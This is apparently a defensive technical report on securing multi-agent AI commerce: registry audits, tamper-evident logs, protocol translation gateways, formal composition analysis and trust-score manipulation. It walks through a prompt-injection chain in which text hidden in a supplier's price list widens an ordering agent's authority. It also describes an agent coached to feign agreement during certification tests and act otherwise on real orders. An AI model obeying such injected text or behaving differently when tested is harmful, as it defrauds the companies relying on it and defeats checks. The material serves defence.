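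*s = 1 − (1 − aq)ᵐ*

Let *E* be the expected number of rounds until detection. The auditor always needs one round, and with probability 1 − *s* it is then back where it started, so *E = 1 + (1 − s)E*, which gives *E = 1/s*. Multiplying by the time between rounds gives

*expected time to detection = d / (1 − (1 − aq)ᵐ)*

The table is based on four checks every 15 seconds and the assumption that a check always detects an attack on it. The last column shows how many requests from ordinary users the Provider attacks in that time if it receives 1,000 a minute.

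| Share of requests attacked | Expected time to detection | Ordinary requests attacked by then |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 20 seconds | 99 |
| 10 per cent | 44 seconds | 73 |
| 1 per cent | 380 seconds | 63 |
| 0.1 per cent | 63 minutes | 63 |

A Provider that cheats less often stays hidden longer, but gets about the same number of attacks through before it is detected. When *a* is small, the formula is close to *d / (maq)*, so cutting the attack rate to a tenth makes detection take about ten times as long. The number of successful attacks depends mainly on the ratio of ordinary requests to audit checks, which is about 62 in this example.

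Results vary a lot around the averages. To be 99 per cent certain of catching, within one minute, a Provider that attacks 1 per cent of requests, the auditor would have to run its four checks about every half second.

Laws and colleagues tested the formula with a Provider that attacked 30 per cent of requests. They left out attacks on identity verification, so only three of the four checks could find anything. The formula predicts 3.6 detections in a minute under those conditions, and the measured results were close to the predictions.

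### When the Provider can recognise an auditor

All these figures assume that the Provider can't tell auditors from ordinary users. If it can, it will answer auditors correctly and cheat everyone else, so *a* is zero for every check. Laws and colleagues advise auditors to use the same software and similar network connections as other users, to vary the timing of their checks, and to imitate normal activity.

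That may be difficult in SAGA. Each account belongs to one verified person, so an auditor can't freely create new accounts. An account that keeps registering agents and revoking them a few seconds later also looks unusual. Several companies could share the work so that no single account stands out.

A Provider that targets one victim doesn't need to recognise auditors. The test attacked all users alike, but a rival might bribe an administrator to hide only company B's sales agent. Every audit with newly registered test agents would then find nothing wrong, and the formula would not apply. Company B would do better to have business partners look up its real sales agent at irregular times and compare the answers with the policy it set.

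Laws and colleagues propose responding to a detected attack by reinstalling the affected part from a trusted copy while users pause their agents. This removes an intruder, but customers of a dishonest registry company need a different registry.

### What the four defences cost

The fourth defence, SAGA-HYB, divides users and agents among several separate Providers, called shards. Agents with sensitive tasks go to a shard with Byzantine replication, and the others go to shards with lower overhead, most of which use monitoring. A router sends each request to the right shard. If an attacker takes over one of ten equal shards, about a tenth of the records are at risk. The router also needs protection because it handles every request.

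The table compares how many contact requests each version can handle and how long one request takes. The times are for two agents in Europe and Asia that use a Provider in the United States.

| Version | Requests handled, compared with SAGA | Time per contact request |
|---|---|---|
| SAGA without extra defences | 100 per cent | 0.32 seconds |
| Byzantine replication | About 1 per cent | 2.45 seconds |
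| Monitoring | About 95 per cent | 0.33 to 0.34 seconds |
| Audits | About 85 per cent | 0.33 to 0.34 seconds |
| Hybrid, one Byzantine shard in ten | Not given | 0.63 seconds on average |

Byzantine replication is slow mainly because the copies have to exchange messages with one another before each change. With Raft, the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of copies, but with Byzantine protocols it often grows with the square of that number.

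The extra two seconds hardly matter for one pump order. In the example tasks, processing by the language models took 8 to 34 seconds, and the agents contact the Provider only when they need a new token. The drop in capacity matters more to the registry company, which might need far more hardware to serve the same customers.

The hybrid's 0.63 seconds is an average over all shards. With *n* shards, of which *b* use Byzantine replication, the average is

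*router time + ((n − b) × T(monitoring) + b × T(Byzantine)) / n*

For nine monitored shards and one Byzantine shard, the second part is about 0.54 seconds, and the router adds roughly 0.09. An agent on the Byzantine shard still waits about two and a half seconds. The hybrid keeps the overall delay down by protecting fewer agents, so somebody has to decide which ones need protection.

The test conditions limit how widely these figures apply. Laws and colleagues measured capacity on a single computer with 16 processor cores, so the copies didn't have to communicate over long distances. Copies run by independent organisations would probably be slower. They replicated only the database in the performance tests, but a complete Byzantine system would have to replicate the access control software too. The ordinary version used RethinkDB and the Byzantine one used BigchainDB, so part of the gap may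 come from the database products.

The overhead of audits depends on how many there are. The 85 per cent figure comes from tests in which audits made up a quarter of all traffic. On a busy registry, four checks every 15 seconds would be a tiny share of the traffic and would add much less overhead.

### Why none of them keeps private data secret

A Provider can copy company B's email address and passphrase and still answer every request correctly. A Byzantine system doesn't prevent this, because its replicas agree on changes to the records but each can read the records it stores. An auditor sees only the Provider's answers, so an audit wouldn't detect the copying. A monitor would also miss it, because it looks for wrong answers and wrong changes to the database, and copying data causes neither.

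Some of the defences create more places where data could leak. Byzantine replication needs four copies where Raft needs three, and a dishonest operator who controls just one copy can leak the data. The monitor has to read decrypted requests, including the passphrases users send when they log in.

The safest approach is to give the Provider less to steal. In SAGA, the Provider stores only a hash of the passphrase, but users send the passphrase itself when they register and log in. They already have a signing key, so they could log in by signing a random challenge instead, and the Provider would never receive a passphrase. The Provider would still need the contact policies, which reveal whom company B trades with.

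### How a hash-chained log works

Suppose company B revokes its sales agent and discovers a week later that other agents can still reach it. The registry's log should record what the registry did with the revocation request, but the people who run the registry may be able to edit the log.

A hash chain makes editing harder to hide. Each entry *eᵢ* gets a hash *hᵢ* that also covers the hash of the entry before it:

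*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)*

Suppose the log has four entries. In the first, company B registers its sales agent, and in the second it allows company A's buying agent to make contact. In the third, the Provider hands out a one-time key, and in the fourth company B revokes the sales agent. If someone changes or removes the second entry, the hash stored with the third no longer matches, and anyone who recomputes the chain will notice.

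If someone removes the fourth entry, however, the first three still form a valid chain. No later entry refers to the missing one, so the log looks as if company B had never revoked anything. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safety check for AI agents that design genomes, notes that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain.

Nguyen and Husain found the same gap in the log of their trust system, ATI. Their check caught changed entries and forged signatures but not deletions from the end of the log. Tallam measured the gap by deleting one randomly chosen entry from a log in each of 2,000 trials. The hash chain alone revealed 88.2 per cent of the deletions, and those it missed were all at the end. When Tallam also recorded a signed statement of the latest hash at intervals, the check caught every deletion.

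The 88.2 per cent figure is a poor guide to a real attack. A random deletion hits the last of *n* entries with probability 1/*n*, so the result mostly reflects how short the logs were, at about eight or nine entries. An attacker would choose what to delete, and could hide the most recent events by cutting them all off the end of the log, which the chain alone would never reveal.

### What a stolen logging key allows

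A plain hash chain contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can change the second entry and recompute all the later hashes. Signing each entry prevents this as long as the attacker doesn't have the signing key. An attacker who has it can write a different history, in which company B never revoked its agent, and every hash and signature will be valid.

Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI's log has this weakness. In their design, an organisation signs log entries with the same key it uses for its agents' certificates. Someone who stole that key could therefore issue a false certificate and remove the evidence of its use. With separate keys, a thief would at least have to steal both. A rogue registry operator already has the logging key, so it doesn't have to steal anything.

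The remedy is an external anchor. At regular intervals, the registry gives the latest hash and the number of entries to someone it doesn't control. If the log later has fewer entries, or a different hash at that position, the outsider can prove that someone has rewritten it. Kodathala suggests storage that blocks changes and deletions, or a public log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) puts the anchors on a blockchain, so outsiders can check them without trusting the operator.

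An anchor protects only the log entries made before it. If the registry anchors its log every hour, an operator can remove a revocation logged at 14:10 at any time before the 15:00 anchor, which will then match the shortened log. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, therefore suggests anchoring after every privileged action in high-risk settings. For the registry, that would include every revocation and every change to a contact policy. Someone who steals the logging key can still forge new entries after the last anchor, so the registry has to replace a stolen key quickly.

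The anchor also has to be the same for everyone. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could keep two logs, each a valid chain with its own anchors, and show company B the one that contains the revocation and company A the one that doesn't.

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a draft design for an agent registry, uses a transparency log against this kind of rewriting. The log publishes signed checkpoints with its size and a hash of its contents. Anyone can request a proof that a particular entry is in the log, and another that a newer checkpoint only adds to an older one. If the operator shows companies A and B different logs, they will notice when they compare checkpoints, but until then the operator can keep up the deception. Courtney and colleagues also warn that compromising the key that signs the checkpoints would make every record in the log untrustworthy.

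### Events that never reach the log

The easiest way for an operator to hide a revocation is not to record it. The log's hashes, signatures and anchors will not reveal the missing entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches its recorder.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) recommends comparing a log with a second record kept by a different party. In an invented example, a firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The mail server's log shows that one such email went out, but the approval server's log contains no matching approval. The missing approval disproves the firm's statement only if the approval log is complete for that period, because a lost entry could have recorded the approval.

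Company B can apply this to the registry by keeping its own record of every change it requests. It should also demand a signed receipt proving that the change is in the transparency log. If the registry refuses, company B can immediately warn company A about the revocation directly. If the registry issues a receipt but later shows a log without the entry, company B can use the receipt to prove that the registry changed its records.

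## Translation gateways: keeping integrity when messages are rewritten

The gateway's operator reads the order that company A signed and writes the one that company B receives. A dishonest operator, or an attacker who has broken into the gateway, can change an order for 200 pumps to 2,000. When company B confirms 2,000, the same person can change the number in the confirmation back to 200, so company A doesn't notice anything wrong until the pumps arrive.

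### Why the signature no longer matches

Company A's signature covers the exact text of its A2A order. Company B's MCP tool requires different field names and a different structure, so the gateway has to rewrite the text.

| Company A's signed order | Company B's MCP call |
|---|---|
| Task: create order | Tool name: create_order |
| Quantity: 200 | qty: 200 |
| Unit price: 40 euros | unit_price: 40, currency: EUR |
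| Spending limit: 10,000 euros | No matching field |
| Signature over everything above | Does not match the new text |

A standard form, like the one A2A uses for signed agent cards, doesn't solve this, because "quantity" and "qty" are still different characters.

The hash changes completely whether the gateway renames a field or adds a zero to the quantity, so company B can't tell an honest translation from a fraudulent one by checking company A's signature against the new text. Company B can't trade through the gateway if it rejects every order that fails the check, but if it ignores the failures, anyone can order pumps in company A's name.

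### A spending limit with no field to hold it

Company A puts its limit in the order so that company B can refuse anything the buying agent has no authority to buy. Suppose the 40-euro pump has sold out. Company B's software replaces it with the next model, at 55 euros, unless that would take the order over the buyer's limit. The new total for 200 pumps is 11,000 euros, which is over the limit, so the software should not make the substitution. But the gateway left out the limit because it had nowhere to put it, so company B ships the more expensive pumps. Company A's policy checker can't prevent this, because it approved the order before it was sent, when the total was 8,000 euros.

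Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, describe the same loss inside a single system. A user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The agent's credential states only that it may send mail, and the mail server checks only that the credential is valid. Every check passes, but none enforces the user's decision. Their model loses no restrictions between checkpoints as long as each translation preserves the labels that carry them. They have not measured this in a deployed system, and the gateway can't meet the condition for the pump order.

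The gateway could refuse the order and tell company A which field it can't translate. That may lose a sale, but it doesn't hide the problem. The gateway could also write the limit into a comment, but company B's software may not read it there. The best solution is for company B to add a field for the limit to its tool. *ProtocolBench* (2025), which compares protocols for multi-agent systems, uses bridges that may rearrange fields but never alter business content or security markers. A gateway that followed this rule would have to refuse any order whose limit it couldn't carry over.

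Existing translators don't handle such cases consistently. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined software that converts requests between the formats of different language-model providers. In one experiment, six translators received 22 versions of a conversation in which an instruction partway through told the model that a command tool was now disabled. Two translators kept the instruction, two rejected the request with an error, one deleted the instruction without warning, and one turned it into an ordinary user message, which has less authority. The target format could have held the instruction in its original place and role.

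With the instruction in place, gemini-3.5-flash-lite refused to use the disabled tool in all 11 trials at each of two positions in the conversation, but it never refused after the instruction was deleted. When the instruction arrived as a user message, the tested models still obeyed it in five of six combinations of model and position.

In a wider test, 127 of 685 completed translations (18.5 per cent) silently changed something that the target format could have preserved, even though the output passed format checks. The requests were synthetic, so this is not a rate for real traffic, and the translators tested do not handle agent protocols. Company B still has the same problem, because its software can confirm that "qty" contains a number, but not that company A wrote that number or that nothing is missing.

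### Four remedies and what company B must trust

The simplest remedy is for the gateway to verify company A's signature, translate the order and sign the translation with its own key. Company B can then check that the order hasn't changed since it left the gateway, but it has to trust the gateway's operator, software and key for everything before that.

Company B also needs a list of the gateways that may send orders for company A, or any gateway with a registered key could invent an order from A. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (2026), a design in which agents exchange messages through servers, includes a test for this mistake. The attacker signed a message with a valid key that belonged to a different domain from the claimed sender's. The software rejected the message only because it compared the two domains.

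*A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026), an internet draft that expired in September 2026, requires translation gateways to authenticate the agents on both sides and log each translation. An intermediary that adds a new signature must also preserve evidence of the sender's original one.

The second remedy does this by including company A's signed order in the MCP call, for instance as an extra argument. Company B verifies the signature with company A's key from the registry. This proves what company A ordered, but a dishonest gateway can attach the genuine order for 200 pumps to a call for 2,000. Company B therefore has to compare the original with the call, so it needs software that can read at least the quantity, price, limit and delivery address in an A2A order.

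The original order has to name company B as well as carry a unique order number, or the gateway could send the same signed order to a second pump maker. Anbiaee and colleagues recommend that any layer between protocols preserve at least the identity, capabilities and origin behind a message. They also recommend that the layer tie the message to its protocol context, which makes it harder to relay the message elsewhere or force a weaker protocol.

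For the third remedy, the companies agree on a fixed translation procedure *T*. The gateway sends company A's original order *m*, its signature and the translated order *m′*. Company B verifies the signature on *m*, runs *T* itself and accepts the order only if

*H(T(m)) = H(m′)*

If company B has both texts, it can also compare them directly. The hashes are useful when one text is elsewhere, for example in an auditor's archive.

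*T* must always give the same output for the same input, so it can't add the current time or a random identifier. Both sides also need the same version of *T*. In the experiment with the disabled tool, version 5 of one translator kept the instruction, while version 7 rejected the request.

Li and colleagues propose a gateway that first converts every message into a common intermediate form. With direct translation, eight protocols need 8 × 7 = 56 one-way translators. With a common form, each protocol needs one translator in and one out, or 16 in total. Fewer translators are easier to check, but any field the common form lacks is lost between every pair of protocols. Li and colleagues accept that complete translation may not always be possible. They also list parsing with the help of a language model as a candidate technique, but using it would make it hard for company B to reproduce the result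 exactly.

A match proves that the gateway followed *T*, but *T* itself may be faulty. If it drops the spending limit, company B's copy of *T* drops it too, and the hashes still match. Developers can look for such faults by translating a message into the other format and back. *AgentHub* (2025) proposes such round trips for agent descriptions, to find which fields, including permissions, get lost. But two mistakes can cancel out. A translator that writes 40 euros as 40 cents, and reads 40 cents as 40 euros, passes every round trip even though company B sees a price of 40 cents. *LLM-Rosetta* (2026), which describes one of the six translators, therefore also tests conversion from one provider's format to another's, which reveals differences in meaning.

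Company A could instead run *T* before it sends the order and sign the hash of the result. Company B would then need only the MCP call and company A's signature, and would not have to read A2A. But company A would have to know company B's format, which it wanted the gateway to handle.

If the translation isn't exactly repeatable, a program can compare the contents of the two messages instead of their hashes. Liu, Han and colleagues built a checker called isloss, which converts both messages into a common form and applies 27 rules about what must be preserved, such as who wrote an instruction and whether a tool reported an error. It found 95 of 125 planted faults and raised 2 false alarms on 100 permitted changes. A checker this accurate would help company B find careless translations, but an attacker could look for changes that it misses.

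The fourth remedy is to send the order through two gateways run by different companies and compare what arrives. Company B must recognise the two messages as one order, or it will ship 400 pumps. It also has to compare fields instead of hashes, since two honest gateways may word the same order differently. If the quantities differ, company B knows that something is wrong but not which gateway is at fault, so either operator can block an order by altering it.

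Agreement between the gateways is good evidence only if they fail independently. If each garbles one order in 100 and their faults are unrelated, both will garble the same order about once in 10,000. If they use the same translation library, both may garble an order in the same way once in 100, and company B will see two matching but wrong orders.

| Remedy | What company B must trust, besides the registry's keys | What can still go wrong |
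|---|---|---|
| The gateway signs the new order | The gateway's operator, software and key | The gateway changes the quantity and signs the result |
| The signed original travels inside the new order | Its own software for reading the original | Company B verifies the original but carries out a different call |
| Company B repeats the translation | The translation procedure | The procedure itself drops the spending limit |
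| Company B compares two gateways | That at least one gateway is honest and correct | Both gateways share a fault or work together |

The second remedy is the best starting point for companies that have never traded. Once company B has the signed original, it can compare the important fields or repeat the whole translation without trusting the gateway. The gateway can still read or delay the order. Company B's confirmation needs the same protection on the way back. In the tests by Liu, Han and colleagues, 203 of 558 translated reply streams caused an error or a corrupted message in at least one of the official programs that read them.

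### Microsoft's bridge between A2A and MCP

AgentMesh, the identity and trust software whose handshake company B uses, also contains a protocol bridge that supports A2A, MCP, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and the Inter-Agent Trust Protocol (IATP). Before the bridge sends a message, it checks that the receiving agent is trusted and starts a handshake if necessary. It then translates the message if the two sides use different protocols.

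In Microsoft's published mapping from A2A to MCP, the bridge copies the A2A field "task_type" into the MCP tool's name and "parameters" into the tool's arguments. Microsoft gives no rule for anything else, such as a signature, an order number or an expiry time. If company A puts its spending limit outside "parameters", the mapping drops it. If company A puts the limit inside "parameters", the bridge copies it into the arguments, and company B's tool may use it, ignore it or reject the call.

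None of the four remedies is part of this procedure. The steps Microsoft lists for sending a message do not include signing the translated version, attaching the original or comparing the two. IATP comes closest to the second remedy. Microsoft says it can wrap any protocol, so the bridge forwards IATP messages unchanged, but company B would need software to unwrap them.

The bridge also forwards a message unchanged when it doesn't recognise the combination of protocols. This departs from Microsoft's general principle for AgentMesh, which is to fail closed, meaning that access is denied when a check can't succeed. The table of failures prescribes refusal for an expired challenge, an invalid signature or a malformed permission, but forwarding for an unknown protocol combination.

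A message that the bridge passes on untranslated is a risk when the receiving software is not strict. An agent built on a language model may read the raw text of an unfamiliar order and guess what it means. A filter behind the bridge that looks for a total in the "arguments" field may find no such field and let the order pass. Microsoft could argue that translation is not a security check, because the receiving agent has already passed the trust check, an untouched message keeps its valid signature, and strict software will reject a format it can't read. A company that uses the bridge can protect less strict software by listing the protocol pairs it supports and returning an error for all others.

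Two other features of AgentMesh look like integrity checks but offer company B little protection. The first is an HMAC, a hash computed with a secret key, which guards the software's stored records of other agents. The key is in the same memory as the records, so an attacker who can change a record can also compute a new HMAC for it. Microsoft acknowledges that the HMAC detects only accidental damage and recommends moving the key to a separate process, protected hardware or a remote signing service.

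The bridge can also add a footer to a message, showing the agent's identifier and trust score. The footer is ordinary text, so anyone could imitate it. Adding it also changes the message's content, which invalidates any existing signature over that content.

### From protocol text to a model that a program can check

Even a perfect translation can create a weakness, because one protocol may depend on a check that the other lacks. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang call the missing property composition safety. Their principle is that a security property may hold for each of two protocols and still fail when a bridge joins them. Cryptographers already knew of this problem, and *AgentRFC* cites a 2009 paper by Véronique Cortier and Stéphanie Delaune on combining secure protocols. In agent systems, the bridge also carries text that a language model may treat as an instruction.

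Zheng and Zhang extended this work with three colleagues in June 2026. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, present AgentThread, a method that starts from the protocols' own documents:

1. Researchers collect the specification, data formats, examples and official software of a protocol. They rank these sources in case they contradict each other.
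2. Software helps to extract each rule and records who must follow it, where it comes from, and whether it is a "must", a "should" or a "may". It also marks rules that have more than one possible reading. For MCP, this produced 37 rules.
3. The researchers turn the rules into steps that an agent, a server or an attacker can take, and into conditions that must always hold. One such condition is that closing a session also cancels its credentials.
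4. A compiler writes the steps and conditions in TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and the moves between them. If a rule is ambiguous, the model includes every reading.
5. A program called TLC explores the states that the model can reach. If it finds one that breaks a condition, it returns the sequence of steps that led there.
6. Where possible, the researchers replay those steps on the protocol's real software.

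The method also separates violations of the standard, where the software doesn't follow a "must" in the specification, from gaps in the design, where the specification has no rule on the matter.

Zheng and colleagues study a bridge by combining the models of two protocols and adding the steps the bridge takes to move information between them. They then ask questions at five layers.

| Layer | Question at the bridge | Failure in the pump order |
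|---|---|---|
| 1. Message format | Is the translated message well formed? | The quantity arrives as text instead of a number |
| 2. Session | Does an event on one side take effect on the other? | Company A cancels the task, but company B's session stays open |
| 3. Identity and authority | Do permissions stay within the original grant? | An agent that may only request quotes can place orders |
| 4. Meaning and consent | Can outside text turn into authority? | A sentence in a catalogue causes a payment |
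| 5. Audit | Can somebody trace the action across the bridge? | Neither company's log shows who changed the order |

The combined models contained 43 security obligations, and TLC found a way to break 30 of them.

| Protocols joined | Obligations | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 |
| Two MCP servers in a chain | 7 | 5 |
| MCP and ACP | 4 | 3 |
| A2A and ACP | 5 | 3 |
| Two A2A systems | 4 | 2 |
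| MCP and Agent Client Protocol, which links code editors to coding agents | 6 | 4 |
| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 |

Two systems that share a protocol also fail, so company A would still face these risks if company B switched to A2A. The combinations with ANP fail despite ANP's strong identity checks.

A smaller share of rules failed than in *AgentRFC*, where 20 of 21 failed, but the two sets of rules are different. Twelve of the 43 obligations are controls that test whether a bridge stays within the rights it has in the model, for example by not inventing a login. If all 12 held, 30 of the other 31 failed.

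### How an MCP answer widens authority in A2A

In the model that joins MCP and A2A, a coordinating program receives answers from MCP tools and gives tasks to A2A agents. Applied to company A, the sequence that TLC found looks like this:

1. The coordinator asks an MCP tool for a supplier's price list. An attacker has hidden a sentence in the list that tells the coordinator to let the ordering agent pay invoices as well.
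2. The tool's answer reaches the coordinator with the sentence intact. The MCP specification requires servers to clean such output, but when Zheng and colleagues sent five test attacks through the official software, all five came out unchanged.
3. The coordinator, which acts as the bridge, carries the text into its A2A tasks.
4. The ordering agent receives the right to pay invoices, which was not in its original grant. A2A has no rule that limits what one agent may pass on to another.
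5. Nobody has a complete record of the change, because the bridge is outside the audit trails of both protocols.

As with any steered agent, signatures and hashes would not reveal the problem. A policy checker that only lets authority shrink along the chain could stop the fourth step, but it needs the original grant. The bridge must therefore carry the grant across, which again requires a field for it in the other protocol.

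Zheng and colleagues also examined who was responsible for each security control. They found only one, ANP's identity check, that a specification assigned to someone and the software enforced. No protocol made anyone responsible for the bridge. If company A discovers the attack above, the maintainers of MCP and A2A can each point out that the harmful step happened outside their protocol. Company A therefore needs a contract with the gateway's operator that lists the fields that must survive translation, the cases in which the gateway must refuse, and the records it must keep.

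### What the models leave out

The models were small, as in *AgentRFC*, so an obligation that holds in them may still fail in a larger system. The model of MCP and A2A had two sessions, three agents, three permissions and eight messages, and the search stopped after 12 operations.

The models also join only two protocols at a time, because three would create far more states and make it harder to tell which bridge caused a failure. If company A's order passed through a second gateway to a parts supplier that uses ANP, no model would cover the whole route.

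Most of the results also lack a test on a running bridge. The researchers tested software for two of the eight combinations, the chain of MCP servers and the link between MCP and the Agent Client Protocol. For the link, they mostly inspected source code and ran one attack. The sequence from MCP to A2A exists only in the model, but both of its underlying weaknesses, unfiltered text and unlimited delegation, appeared when the researchers tested each protocol's software separately. They used version 0.3.25 of the A2A kit, which predates A2A 1.0.

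The first layer does not appear in the results for any of the eight combinations, so the 30 failures concern authority, consent, sessions and audit trails. They provide almost no evidence on how often a gateway garbles a quantity. The tests of translators by Liu, Han and colleagues are more useful for that, although they cover a different kind of format.

### Words that the two companies understand differently

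Suppose the gateway is honest, the signed original travels inside the MCP call, and every hash matches. Company A's agent marks the order "urgent", meaning that the pumps should arrive this month. Company B's agent interprets "urgent" as next-day air delivery at the buyer's expense. Company A then receives a large freight bill, even though its message arrived unaltered.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an experiment to test whether two agents use a word the same way. Both agents receive the same cases, for example descriptions of past orders, and answer "applies", "doesn't apply" or "undecided" for each one. A public record stores the answers so that outsiders can check the result. If the agents rarely contradict each other, the word joins a certified vocabulary, and the agents use only certified words for important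 decisions.

A few lucky answers should not be enough to certify a word. Let *k* be the number of cases in which both agents gave a definite answer, *c* the number of contradictions among them, and *p = c/k*. Schoenegger and colleagues estimate an upper limit *u* for the true rate of contradiction with a formula known as the Wilson bound:

*u = (p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)) / (1 + z²/k)*

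The value of *z* depends on the desired confidence and is about 1.645 for 95 per cent. The word passes if *u* is below a chosen threshold and the agents gave enough definite answers. With no contradictions, the formula shrinks to

*u = z² / (k + z²)*

For a threshold of 5 per cent, "urgent" would need 52 cases without a contradiction. With one contradiction, it would need 87.

Schoenegger and colleagues treat the confidence level as guaranteed, but the Wilson bound is an approximation. If the agents really contradict each other in 5 per cent of cases, they pass 52 cases without a contradiction with probability 0.95⁵², or about 7 per cent, instead of the intended 5. An exact calculation requires 59 cases, so company B can remove this small difference by testing seven more.

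In simulations with six colour words, agents that used only certified words contradicted each other about 2 per cent of the time, however much their understanding of the full vocabulary differed. The method achieved this by excluding words. When the agents' meanings were random, it certified no words in 95 of 100 runs.

The researchers also trained two versions of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to judge online content by slightly different standards. Two of the six words, "benign" and "sensitive", passed certification. Disagreement fell from 5.3 per cent with all six words to 2.6 per cent with those two. The test used 50 new cases, giving at most 100 comparisons for two words, so the lower figure probably reflects no more than two contradictions. The words that failed were "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", which a moderation system can hardly do without. Companies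 A and B might likewise agree on the meaning of "pump" but continue to dispute the meaning of "urgent".

A certificate can also become outdated. When the researchers changed one simulated agent's understanding after certification, disagreement on the certified words rose from 2.2 to 4.6 per cent. Repeating the test found the affected word and removed it. Company B would therefore have to repeat the test whenever either company replaced its model or rewrote its prompt.

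The method certifies only single words for one pair of agents, so two agents may agree on "high" and on "risk" and still disagree on "high-risk". It also relies on the agents answering honestly. Schoenegger and colleagues consider it unlikely that current agents could plan to feign agreement during a test and exploit the difference later. But a rogue operator could plan this for the agent by instructing it to use the ordinary meaning of "urgent" during tests and the expensive one for real orders.

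The experiments also had no gateway between the agents. If a gateway turns company A's "urgent" into company B's "priority 1", the companies need to send the test cases through it too, and repeat the test when its operator changes the mapping. Units, currencies and dates don't need this test, because the companies can define them in the order format and check them with ordinary code. Certification is more useful for terms that call for judgement, such as "equivalent model", where someone has to decide whether another pump counts.

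## Trust-score manipulation: how penalties work and how they are gamed

Company A's buying agent has to choose company B before sending it an order, and it ignores pump makers with low trust scores. A dishonest pump maker can therefore gain a lot by changing a few scores. Even if the registry's operator is honest, the pump maker can influence the reports about past conduct that the scores depend on.

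### How AgentMesh turns conduct into a score

In AgentMesh, the Microsoft software whose handshake company B uses, a trust score is a whole number from 0 to 1,000. Microsoft divides the scale into five tiers: "verified partner" from 900, "trusted" from 700, "standard" from 500, "probationary" from 300, and "untrusted" below that. By default, agents need a score of at least 700 to communicate freely. Standard agents have restricted access, and agents below 500 have none.

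The score is a weighted sum of five dimensions, and Microsoft names a source of information for each. The last column of the table is for an agent that scores perfectly on four dimensions and zero on security.

| Dimension | Weight | Source | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 0.25 | Results of policy checks | 250 |
| Security posture | 0.25 | Security incidents | 0 |
| Output quality | 0.20 | Whether other agents accept its work | 200 |
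| Resource efficiency | 0.15 | Staying within computing budgets | 150 |
| Collaboration health | 0.15 | Share of handshakes that succeed | 150 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 750 |

An agent with the worst possible security record can therefore score 750 and count as trusted. If it also fails every policy check, it still scores 500, the same as a newcomer. Company A can prevent this by requiring a minimum in each dimension as well as a minimum total, but an honest agent with one weak dimension would then lose business too.

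Both AgentMesh specifications, from July 2025 and May 2026, use these five weights. Both specifications are still drafts numbered 1.0, although Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit* lists release notes for version 4.0.0 of the toolkit they belong to. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* has a different formula with four parts: compliance (0.35), task success (0.25), behaviour (0.25) and identity (0.15). An agent with zero for behaviour and full marks elsewhere gets 750 under that formula too. The documents also differ on starting scores, decay and quarantine, so company A has to check which rules its installed version applies.

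### Six manipulations and their remedies

| Manipulation | What the dishonest pump maker does | Main remedy | What the remedy costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported score | Writes a perfect score into its own agent card | Use only the score in the registry | Everyone depends on the registry |
| Betrayal after good conduct | Delivers small orders, then takes the money for a large one | Let old credit decay, and give large orders more weight | Honest agents lose points when they have no work |
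| False identities (Sybil attack) | Runs 50 agents that pose as satisfied customers | Make each identity expensive | Honest newcomers pay as well |
| Mutual endorsement | Has its own agents vouch for one another | Signed endorsements, weighted by who signs | Firms without contacts get none |
| False complaints | Reports company B's good pumps as broken | Require proof of purchase, and penalise false reports | Real victims find it harder to complain |
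| Re-entry under a new name (whitewashing) | Abandons a bad record and registers again | Attach the record to the operator | The registry has to verify who each operator is |

Self-reported scores are the easiest to deal with. An AgentMesh card has a field for the agent's own trust score, which defaults to 1.0, the maximum. The handshake ignores these scores, and Microsoft forbids using them for any access decision. That protects company A as long as ordinary code makes the decision. A language model that reads the whole card may still treat the score as accurate, much as the host agent in LevelBlue's experiment accepted RogueAgent's description.

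### How much a bad act costs

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Skillsets on the Chain*, describe a network in which agents offer packaged abilities, such as an AI model or a script. An AI verifier tests whether each package does what its description claims and gives it a score *s* from 0 to 1. The network then updates the trust score *T* of the agent that offered it:

*T(new) = ρ × T(old) + (1 − ρ) × s*

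This is a moving average in which recent acts count more than old ones. The inertia *ρ* sets how much of the old score is kept at each update. Gao and colleagues don't fix its value, but 0.9 is a useful example.

Suppose an agent has a perfect score of 1.0 and then commits only wholly bad acts, with *s* = 0. Each act multiplies the score by 0.9, so it falls to 0.90, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.53 and 0.48, dropping below 0.5 on the seventh act. If each act is an order for 8,000 euros that the pump maker never delivers, it has collected 56,000 euros by then.

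Once the score drops below a threshold, the network can block the agent's public key or take a deposit the agent paid in advance. But the verifier can be wrong. It correctly judged all 50 AI models in a test, including 10 deceptive ones, but only 84 per cent of 1,478 features in a set of scripts. The experiments did not include an agent that tried to game the average.

AgentMesh updates each dimension with the same kind of average, and its default setting corresponds to an inertia of 0.9. After *n* security failures, an agent that is otherwise perfect has a total of

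*750 + 250 × 0.9ⁿ*

This never falls below 750, so security failures alone can't lower the average enough to remove the agent's "trusted" label. Microsoft also specifies a direct deduction of up to 100 points for a serious incident. Four deductions of 100 points would take the agent from 1,000 to 600. But the deductions might disappear if the software later recomputes the total from the five dimensions, so company A should test for this.

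The penalties in the calibration guide look severe, but they apply to one part of the score before weighting.

| Event | Deduction from one part | Weight of that part | Drop in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violation | 50 | 0.35 | 17.5 |
| Failed task | 100 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Unusual behaviour | 200 | 0.25 | 50 |
| Quarantine | 500 | 0.25 | 125 |

By these deductions alone, a perfect agent could violate 17 policies and still have 702.5 points.

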